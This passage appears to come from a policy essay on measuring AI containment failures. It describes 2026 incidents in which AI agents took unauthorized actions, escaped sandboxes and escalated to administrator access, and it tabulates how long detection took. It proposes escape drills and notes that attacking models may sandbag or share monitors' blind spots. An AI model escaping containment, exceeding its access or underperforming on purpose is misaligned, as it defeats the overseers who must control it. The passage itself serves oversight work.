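Separate counts would avoid the worst of this problem, since the number of escapes can't rise just because minor incidents become rarer. A developer could publish how many times a system took an unauthorized action, how many of those actions got past a boundary, and how many did harm outside, along with the number of runs it had searched. The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones. Public registers could also help if they recorded the containment outcome separately. The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) explains why the organization's monitor labels an event an "incident or hazard", but that label doesn't show which safeguards held.

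Detection time is easier to measure than a failure probability, and the 2026 disclosures already allow a comparison.

| | Activity began | Detection | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's runs | 25 July | 28 July | About 3 days |
| OpenAI's agents, from internet access to the alert that led to a shutdown | 8 July | 19 July | 11 days |
| Earliest of Anthropic's first three incidents | April | 24 July | About 3 months |
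| Anthropic's fourth incident | January | August | About 7 months |

All these delays are far too long. At Hugging Face, the agents went from running code in one worker process to administrator-level access across several groups of servers in under 13 hours. OpenAI says that its new monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach, which would have been early enough. But it made that estimate with hindsight, and an alert on 27 June, two weeks before the breach, did not prevent it. Time until someone stops the system is therefore a better measure than time until an alert. AISI did well on the time between alert and shutdown, ending all the runs within an hour.

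Developers could also hold drills that assume prevention has failed, much as the NRC's 24-hour goal assumes that the core is already damaged. Staff would instruct a capable model to escape a sandbox and reach a harmless dummy target, then record which safeguards held and how long the others took to respond. If the people on call didn't know it was a drill, developers could also measure how often they stop a run when they should. OpenAI is developing tools that would have its own models regularly attack its research environments, so part of this may soon be routine.

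Drill results can still be misleading if the attacking model performs below its ability or has the same blind spots as the model that monitors it. Using attacking models from several developers would reduce that risk. Strictly, the count of successes also restarts at zero whenever the developer changes the model or the sandbox, so a company that releases a new model every few months would need at least 29 varied drills that it could repeat each time.
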